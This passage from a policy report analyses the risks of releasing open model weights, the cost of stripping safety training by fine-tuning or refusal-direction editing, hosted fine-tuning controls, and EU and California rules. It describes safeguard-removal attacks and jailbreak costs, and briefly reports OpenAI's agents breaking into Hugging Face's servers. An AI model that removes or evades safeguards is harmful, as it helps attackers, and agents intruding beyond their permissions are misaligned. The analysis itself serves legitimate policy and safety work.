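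The fourth step is true only of determined attackers. Refusal training still protects people who use the model unmodified, such as someone in distress who asks about self-harm. But getting around it doesn't take much determination. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

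Even if all four steps are sound, they don't show that a developer should withhold the model. That conclusion also depends on whether the unprotected model would let people do serious harm that they couldn't do already. Lermen and colleagues judged the risk from their altered Llama 2 to be low, partly because other people had already published versions of Llama 2 that would help with nearly anything.

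### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other sources:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) turns this idea into a procedure. An analyst first names a specific threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then presents evidence of what open models add to the threat, assesses how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure themselves and judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake intimate images of real people. They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had left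 out part of the comparison.

The US government took a similar approach. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act. President Biden had asked for the report in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

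Both documents assessed the models of 2024, and a judgement of marginal risk goes out of date when either the risk from open models or the baseline it is compared with changes. The low rating for software flaws is the clearest example, since some open models can now write working exploits.

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what an attacker would pay to get around the safeguards of existing models, as well as on the cost of removing the new model's. Suppose a new open model has the same abilities as a closed one. If the closed model is as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5, for which the median expected cost was $164, the release saves an attacker little except the trouble of repeating the search after each patch. If the closed model is as well defended as Claude Fable 5, for which a random search would cost more than $14,200, an open model whose safety training anyone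 can remove for $500 saves the attacker a great deal. The size of that saving is uncertain, because an expert working by hand might jailbreak the closed model for much less than $14,200. But better protection for closed models still raises the marginal risk of an open model with equal abilities.

The comparison also depends on which existing models are included. Developers of open models often compare a new release with other open models, so each release can seem acceptable while total risk keeps rising. If each release raises the risk left by the previous one by 5%, and every developer considers that immaterial, ten releases raise the risk by 63% (1.05^10 = 1.63), although nobody agreed to an increase that large. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers periodically review this cumulative trend as well as each release.

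### How far open models lag behind

Open models have been catching up with closed ones, at least in cybersecurity. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity in 2025. By July 2026 it found that two open models did about as well on a set of cyber tasks as closed models released four or five months before them. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested one of the two in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and found a similar lag on cybersecurity and a longer one on overall ability.

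The last row of the table comes from a joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. Its foreword cites an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Open model | Subject | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
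|---|---|---|---|
| Open models in 2024 | Various tasks | Best closed models | 5 to 22 months |
| Open models in 2025 | Cybersecurity | Best closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Zhipu's newest model, September 2026 | Building exploits | Claude Mythos Preview | 5 months |

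These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a precise trend. The lag also varies within cybersecurity. Kimi K3 fell well short of the top American models on tasks that required running the attacker's own code on a target, but Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

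The House foreword concludes that Chinese models no longer stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but the lag in its own example is five months, which is only slightly shorter. The level of ability that open models have reached matters more. A five-month lag was not alarming when the best closed models were poor at hacking, but it is far more serious now that Anthropic has considered a model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release.

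That example also shows why an open model's lag behind the closed frontier doesn't guarantee a low marginal risk. Most attackers could not use Mythos Preview, so the first open model to match it would give them a new ability. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe similarly complained that the earlier GLM model was spreading near-frontier abilities freely while defenders had no access to the best closed model. He expects criminals to start selling access to open models that they host themselves, which could let their customers share the high cost of running a large model.

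The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders months to use the stronger closed model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. Defenders benefit only if they have access to the closed model and can make the repairs in time, which may take longer than finding the flaws.

### What defenders and researchers gain

Open weights also have benefits that a restriction would remove. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its investigation. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. A defender in that position benefits from a model whose provider can't block its answers. A closed provider could offer vetted defenders looser filters, but the defenders would need that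 access before an attack began.

Open weights also benefit researchers. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction only because they had access to models' internal numbers, which a customer of a closed service can't see. The developers of the 2024 tamper defences published the defended models, which let outsiders discover that the defences were weak. Without open weights, the public would know much less about the cost of removing safety training and the ways to raise it.

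Another benefit is access for countries that can't build their own models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found large public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, and in 30 of those countries the facilities offered graphics processors. People elsewhere can download a small open model and adapt it to local needs on ordinary servers instead of sending their data to a foreign provider.

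None of this settles whether the benefits of a particular release outweigh its harms. A small model can give a hospital or a university most of what it needs, while the risk of large-scale misuse comes mainly from a few very capable models. Much of the debate is therefore about how capable a model can be before releasing its weights does more harm than good.

### Twenty cents as an argument for openness

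Defenders of open weights often point out that closed models have weaknesses too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* uses the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took ten examples and cost 20 cents, to argue that fine-tuning threatens any model whose provider sells fine-tuning access. If so, restricting weights would block one route to an unsafe model without fixing the more fundamental weakness.

The 20-cent attack shows that, at least in 2023, a hosted model could lose its refusals cheaply, but not that a hosted model is as hard to control as a downloaded one. OpenAI has since tightened its screening, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and scheduled the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models for retirement. The developer of a downloaded model can't take any of these steps.

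The paper also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels. Its evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia processors and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. These are reasonable analogies, but neither involved a restriction on model weights. Employees' use of banned chatbots to save time is also weak evidence of what a determined attacker would do.

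The paper's own remedy is to build controls into AI processors, which would keep signed records of large training runs and report to an oversight body. This would do little about refusal removal, because the runs are so small. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for training at six operations per weight per token. For one pass through 100 examples of 300 tokens each, on a model with 70 billion weights:

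*6 × 70,000,000,000 × 30,000 = about 1.3 × 10^16 operations*

European Union guidelines use 10^23 operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Even a threshold a million times lower for recording training runs would miss this one. Refusal-direction editing involves no training run, so there would be nothing to record. The paper criticises European rules because the most dangerous modifications fall below their thresholds, but its own first proposed rule has the same gap. The proposed controls would work better against large efforts to add dangerous abilities, which take far more computing.

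### The letter of July 2026

The dispute became much more public in July 2026, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the price. The Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies backing it that day, including Microsoft and Palantir. By 3 August, more than 270 backed it, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta.

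The letter reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about competition, lower prices and customers' control over their own data. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and can't easily trace or reverse modified versions. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people can find and fix problems in an open model. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. They don't mention what it costs to remove safeguards.

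Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. He agreed that open models can pose a higher risk because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce this risk, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse a model. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with tighter controls on chips and on large-scale copying of American models' outputs.

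He disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. The signatories' argument fits software better, because a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. Neither side offered measurements, and the balance probably differs between fields.

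Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, several signatories earn their income by hosting them, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei denied that he wanted to protect his company from competition, which is consistent with his opposition to a ban. Mandatory testing could still be harder for open models to pass, because a tester can assess a closed model with its filters but would have to assess an open one without them and with its refusals removed.

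Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Otherwise, if a model failed an American test, a Chinese equivalent could be on Hugging Face a few months later.

### Congress and the White House

In Congress, the debate has been mostly about Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee opened their investigation in April 2026, and in their November report they warn that people can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for "a few thousand dollars in compute". That is several times the price reported for Kimi K2.5, though it could include failed attempts or more thorough removal. The difference hardly matters to the committees' argument, because a criminal group that could afford to run the model could pay either amount.

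The report's recommendations do little about the removal of safety training. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees' chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Those measures would reduce dependence on Chinese companies and the risk of hidden flaws, but they wouldn't affect someone who downloads a model to attack a bank, a point Amodei made in July. The report's foreword mentions attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Connecting those attacks to the cost of removing safety training would require knowing whether the model refused to help in the first place.

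Other proposals would promote open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on 6 September that the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, names Representative Gabe Evans as the sponsor and accuses the bill of double standards.

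The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is broader. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. In September, the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their plans for AI are still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

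The Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November, says officials had not yet restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

### Testing the stripped model before release

Some developers accept that others will remove a model's safeguards but still want to release it. Before release, they can remove the safeguards themselves, try to make the model as dangerous as possible, and compare the result with what is already available. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025.

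Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the safety testing of Inkling, an open model the company released in July 2026. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations test the model, and fine-tuned it to try to bring out its most harmful abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

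A developer running this kind of test assumes that removing safety training costs nothing. That is sensible when the real cost is a few hundred dollars or less, and it avoids arguments about how long a safeguard would last. It also means the developer can do the first half of the test, the removal itself, for little money. The second half, training the model to be better at something dangerous, costs more, and an attacker with more money or a later method may get further than the developer did.

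The result also depends on the baseline. Inkling passed because existing open models were already about as capable in dangerous subjects. Each new Chinese release therefore makes it easier for an American company to justify its next one, and each American release does the same for Chinese companies. A company that compared its model with the open models available on a fixed date would at least notice the accumulated change.

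### Releasing in stages

A developer can also widen access gradually. Thinking Machines Lab suggests monitored access through the company's own service, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders, with each further step depending on evidence from the one before. Tse and colleagues add controlled downloads for approved users. An attacker faces a different cost at each stage:

| Stage | What an attacker has to pay for | Can the developer withdraw access? |
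|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | A jailbreak, and another after each patch | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | About $50 to $85 per job in 2025, plus the risk of a block | Yes |
| Download for approved users | Approval or a leaked copy, then removal | Only from people who have not yet downloaded it |
| Public download | One removal, or a copy of someone else's | No |

The reason to put public download last is that safety training is cheap to remove. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning as a service, so it has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage, though this doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

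Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how short the stages can be. The company first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled settings. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights. Axios described the scheme on 14 August, and noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline. Eleven days is enough for partners to test a model and fix some urgent problems, but it is very little time for everyone else who runs vulnerable software.

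A longer delay would give defenders more time but would also make the open version less useful to them, since attackers keep improving. Competition also limits the delay. If another company is about to publish an equally capable model, the one that waits loses customers and may not prevent much harm.

### Frameworks for deciding

Tse and colleagues offer a fuller procedure for making these decisions. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has to apply it to its own products. The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the remaining risk is acceptable, both for the model as released and for any version that someone has stripped of its safety training or maliciously retrained. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it.

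To place a model, developers weigh its dangerous abilities, who might use them and in what settings, against how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues separate attackers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on tools and jailbreaks that others have published
- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams that can retrain or edit a whole model
- organisations with resources like those of the developer

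The cost of removing safety training determines which groups can do it themselves. According to the framework, the danger from the largest models will probably come mainly from better-resourced groups. It also states that one of these groups can publish a copy without the safety training for everyone else, so a developer can't rely on a high removal cost alone.

The framework recommends stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, but it leaves developers to choose a model's zone by overall judgement. Two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Commercial interests may influence their choice, especially as the framework recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier.

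Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, who should release a model's weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. The July letter puts it on those who want restrictions. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the evidence is weak, as it usually is for a new model. The first rule might keep a useful and harmless model closed for months, while a dangerous model released under the second would already be public when the evidence arrived.

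Other proposals try to make safer releases more attractive to developers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests that laboratories seeking protection from competition law so they can cooperate on security should agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He hopes for safeguards that users can't easily remove, so his plan depends more than the others on making removal harder. Current methods do this only for some kinds of specialist knowledge.

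All of these frameworks are voluntary or still proposals. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release. If that happens, the more cautious company's decision to withhold its own model protects people only to the extent that this model is more capable than the published one.

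## The debate over offering fine-tuning and who answers for a changed model

A company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning still lets customers change the model. Critics have argued that such a company is in effect offering a model without safeguards. If they are right, providers have reason to restrict or close these services. The argument also raises the legal question of who is responsible for a model after someone else has changed it.

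### The same risk as an open model?

Henderson, Qi and colleagues, who carried out the 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, also wrote a policy brief for Stanford University in 2024. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* disputes OpenAI's defence that a language model is not high-risk if the provider rules out dangerous uses, checks for misuse and takes reasonable precautions. That defence holds only if the precautions stay in place, and a fine-tuning service lets customers undo one of them.

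The weaker version of the brief's claim is that fine-tuning brings the risk of a closed model closer to that of an open one. The stronger version is that the risks are the same, because removing the safeguards is "just as easy and affordable". The stronger version fairly described the price in 2023, but it leaves out that a provider can still filter the tuned model's replies, monitor how the customer uses it and close the account. Henderson and colleagues accept that closed models may prove easier to defend in future, though they warn that the defences could involve companies inspecting all their customers' data.

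Later evidence better supports the weaker version. By 2025 screening had raised the price of removing safety training from 20 cents to between $50 and $85 per job, but had not prevented removal. Providers' power to withdraw a model has proved more dependable than screening. When OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo for retirement, it included every tuned version, whereas anyone who retrained Llama 2 in 2023 can run the result indefinitely. But the retirement date was three years after the attack and was part of a wider retirement of old models, and a provider can withdraw a misused model sooner only if it notices the misuse.

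### The brief's recommendations, three years on

Henderson and colleagues recommended that providers warn customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They gave the example of a company that tunes a model for a school app without realising that it has also weakened the model's refusals. The advice is still sensible and easy to follow. But fine-tuning weakens some models' safeguards more than others', so a customer would learn more from a test of the finished model than from a general warning.

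They also wanted policymakers to encourage companies to share their safety tools, so that customers could restore the safeguards after tuning. Most companies kept these tools private, even when they released the model. Sharing would probably help only in part. Attackers would not use the tools, and in the team's own experiment with ordinary instructions, mixing proper refusals into the training data had undone less than half of the damage.

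Some researchers had published detailed instructions for cyberattacks, or links to real malicious websites, to show that a jailbreak worked. Henderson and colleagues also asked governments for guidelines on releasing such material and for legal protection for people who test models responsibly. Companies have since provided some of this, for example through OpenAI's bug bounties. But a company can end such an arrangement, and it doesn't protect researchers from legal action by others.

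The advice that has aged worst is Henderson and colleagues' recommendation to pay less attention to whether a model is open or closed, and more to how people use it. They reasoned that customers could fine-tune most closed models, but OpenAI has not opened its recent flagship models to self-serve tuning. An attacker can download Kimi K3 and change it, but has no legitimate way to change those OpenAI models. The distinction between open and closed therefore matters more in 2026 than it did when the brief came out.

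### What a provider can do

A provider can make its fine-tuning service less useful to attackers in several ways. These affect different parts of the attacker's cost, and each makes the service worse in some way for honest customers.

| Option | Effect on an attacker | Loss to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers | A banned account costs more to replace | Delay, disclosure of their plans, exclusion of some newcomers |
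| Limiting which models they can tune | Removal costs the same but yields a weaker model | No tuning of the newest models |
| Testing after training | More examples and work, more chances of a ban | Some harmless models fail |
| Closing the service | Has to find a jailbreak or use an open model | Tuned models and the work put into them |

Vetting means checking who customers are, and what they want the service for, before they can train anything. Its effect depends on how often the provider's other checks catch an attack. In the earlier example of an attacker whose files work one time in ten, each lost account cost $100 to replace and the whole attempt cost $1,110. If vetting raised the price of a new account to $2,000 (also an invented figure), the sum would be:

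- work on ten submissions: $800
- lost accounts: 9 failures × 25% × $2,000 = $4,500
- training fee: $85
- total: $5,385

If every fine-tuning file worked, the attacker would lose no accounts, and vetting would only make the first one harder to get. Vetting also can't prevent accidents, since a trusted customer's harmless data may weaken a model's refusals as easily as a stranger's. A provider that demands company records or references may also turn away students and small firms that have done nothing wrong.

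Limiting which models customers can fine-tune reduces what an attacker gains from removing safety training, though it doesn't make the removal more expensive. OpenAI's customer guide, *Model optimization*, lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models for tuning on examples. American government testers found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is newer than any of the listed models. By 2026 an attacker could therefore get more from an open model than from a corrupted model on OpenAI's list. The limit also forces honest customers to choose between a model they can tune and a more capable one they can't.

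Testing the finished model makes an attacker submit more files. It costs the provider little. At a hypothetical price of 1 cent per request, a 300-request test would add $3 to a $50 job. Its effectiveness is less certain. OpenAI announced in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored their use. So it was already doing some testing when researchers successfully attacked GPT-4o in January 2025, though its current test may be stricter.

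Closing the fine-tuning service is the most restrictive option, and it leaves attackers with the next cheapest route. An attacker who wants answers from a well-defended closed model would have to search for a jailbreak, which may cost far more than $85. One who only needs a capable model without refusals could use an open model instead, and removing its refusals may cost less in total than one hosted training run.

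Customers also lose the most in this case. When OpenAI launched tuning for GPT-4o, it advertised two early users' results. Cosine had trained the model on examples of real engineers' work for its programming assistant, which solved 43.8% of a standard set of software problems, the best result at the time. Distyl came first on a test of database queries with 71.83%, compared with 92.96% for people. OpenAI picked these successes itself, but they show that some companies had built products on the service.

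### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI has since chosen to close self-serve fine-tuning altogether. OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 and gave three dates:

| From | Who can start a training job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Only organisations that have used the service before |
| 2 July 2026 | Only those that have also run a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody |

The July rule favours active customers without vetting them, so it would stop an honest company from training after a few months' break but let an attacker with a tuned model in regular use continue.

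Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will retire the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on its tuning list on 14 January 2027, eight days after customers can last fine-tune them. A customer who trains a model just before fine-tuning ends can use it for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity, which it offers in some cases.

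OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors. It said that prompting had become "cheaper and faster" and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI did not give misuse as a reason in the quoted passages or in its published timetable.

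Customers have guessed at OpenAI's reasons. One, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests that the company wants to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, supposes that it is short of processors. In the final shutdown, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. The shorter notice is poor evidence of a safety motive, because OpenAI gives no reason for it and may not classify the model as generally available.

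Some people in the industry find the stated reasons plausible. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money compared with better prompts, tools and quality checks. Laurie Voss of the AI company Arize says a few companies train models more than ever, with their own specialists and processors, while everyone else works on the software around the model. Customers between these two groups have more to complain about, and one asked on the forum whether the money and computing spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted.

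Other companies still sold fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement. Sawers reported in May 2026 that customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's dates may not apply on Azure, since Microsoft's *Model retirements* refers customers to a separate schedule for training and running fine-tuned models there.

People can still train adapters for open models, on their own machines or through companies such as Thinking Machines that sell fine-tuning. Screening by such a company does little to stop an attacker, who can download the same weights and rent a processor elsewhere. It mainly protects honest customers from accidents. If OpenAI's former customers move to their own hardware, they will lose that protection, and only they will be able to notice that a tuned model has stopped refusing.

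### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it trained the model. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on these duties in July 2025, which also cover people who modify someone else's model. As WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, a modifier may become a provider by making a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.) The Commission's indicator of such a change is computing:

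*computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model*

Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Someone who modifies a model enough to become its new provider takes on duties only for the modification. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these duties as documentation, a summary of the added training data and a copyright policy. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider has to meet all the duties for such models and notify the European Commission.

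The threshold applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Hosted fine-tuning is hard to classify because the provider runs the training, but the customer requests it and chooses the examples. Either way, the customer would fall far below the one-third threshold and so would not become a provider under the computing test.

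In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have divided responsibility differently, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Copies fine-tuned with less computing counted as "covered model derivatives", as did copies changed by other means, which would include refusal-direction editing. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

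Both sets of rules use a high computing threshold, but they treat changes below it differently. Under the European test, a person who makes a small change does not become a provider, so nobody takes on a provider's duties for the altered version as a new model. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer responsible for that version. This would have closed the gap, but it would also have held developers that published their weights responsible for changes they could neither see nor stop. Some developers would probably have kept their weights private as a result.

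### Forty-five minutes against 116 years

The European threshold is far too high to cover the removal of safety training. Volkov's run on Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes on one GPU. Training Llama-65B, a Meta model of similar size from 2023, took an estimated 116 GPU-years.

- original training: 116 × 365 × 24 × 60 = about 61 million GPU-minutes
- one third of that: about 20 million GPU-minutes
- threshold compared with removal: 20 million ÷ 45 = about 450,000

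The removal run used less than a millionth of the computing used in the original training, and would have to be about 450,000 times longer to reach the threshold. These figures come from two different models, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful. The true gap is probably wider, because Meta trained Llama 3 on about ten times as much text as the older model.

Fine-tuning to remove safety training also falls far below the fallback thresholds. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through 18,000 examples of 300 tokens each takes 2.3 × 10^18 operations for a model with 70 billion weights. Volkov's larger set has about that many examples. The lower threshold, a third of 10^23 operations, is nearly 15,000 times as much, and the higher one, a third of 10^25, is about 1.5 million times as much.

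The one-third threshold is better suited to catching people who add abilities to a model. At $2 per GPU-hour, a third of Llama-65B's training would cost about $680,000. The well-funded adversary OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss, with perhaps a seven-figure budget, could spend more than that. But even this adversary might stay below the threshold for a newer model that took much more computing to train.

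Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. To catch a 45-minute run, the European Commission would have to set it below one millionth of the computing used to train the original model, which would also cover a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it set a high threshold so that most people who fine-tune a model would not take on a provider's duties. Computing is also the wrong thing to measure, because training on a hundred harmful examples takes the same number of operations as training on a hundred polite replies to customers of the same length.

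The wording about a "significant change" in systemic risk could cover removal more directly, since a model that no longer refuses requests for help with weapons may well be riskier than the original. It is unclear whether the wording has any force below the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment, in which exceeding one third creates a presumption of significant change. On that reading, regulators could act against a smaller modification that had a large effect. The European Commission takes a narrower position in its FAQ, where it writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third.

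### Rules based on effects, sharing and use

A rule could instead depend on the effect of the change. For example, people who modify a model might take on duties if their version answers many more harmful requests than the original. This would treat fine-tuning and direct editing alike, regardless of how much computing they took. It would need an agreed set of requests and an agreed judge, and judges can disagree widely about the same replies. It would also cover some honest companies whose fine-tuning on ordinary data had weakened a model's refusals. That may be the right result for a school app, provided the company knew it had to test.

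Lawmakers could also focus on the sharing of stripped models, since most people who use one didn't make it themselves. Requiring hosting sites to remove these models would make them harder to find, at least for casual users, though copies would survive elsewhere. Researchers who use stripped models to study safety would need an exemption, which could resemble the protection that Henderson and colleagues proposed for people who test models.

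Hosted services are easier to regulate because the provider is a known company with records of each fine-tuning job. A law could require the provider to test every fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Henderson and colleagues also suggest licence terms that give customers access to fine-tuning only if they take steps to reduce the risk. Rules like these would raise an attacker's costs on the services they cover. They would also give some attackers another reason to use an open model and some providers another reason to stop selling fine-tuning.

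Laws against the harm itself apply whatever tool the offender used. Henderson and colleagues preferred this focus on how a model is used, which doesn't burden people who change a model for good reasons. But prosecutors usually learn of a crime only after someone has attempted it, and for a biological weapon that may be too late. None of these rules would reliably stop a person who removes the safety training from a downloaded model at home and neither shares the model nor tells anyone. Regulators can identify only the developer beforehand, and the developer can act only before it publishes the weights.
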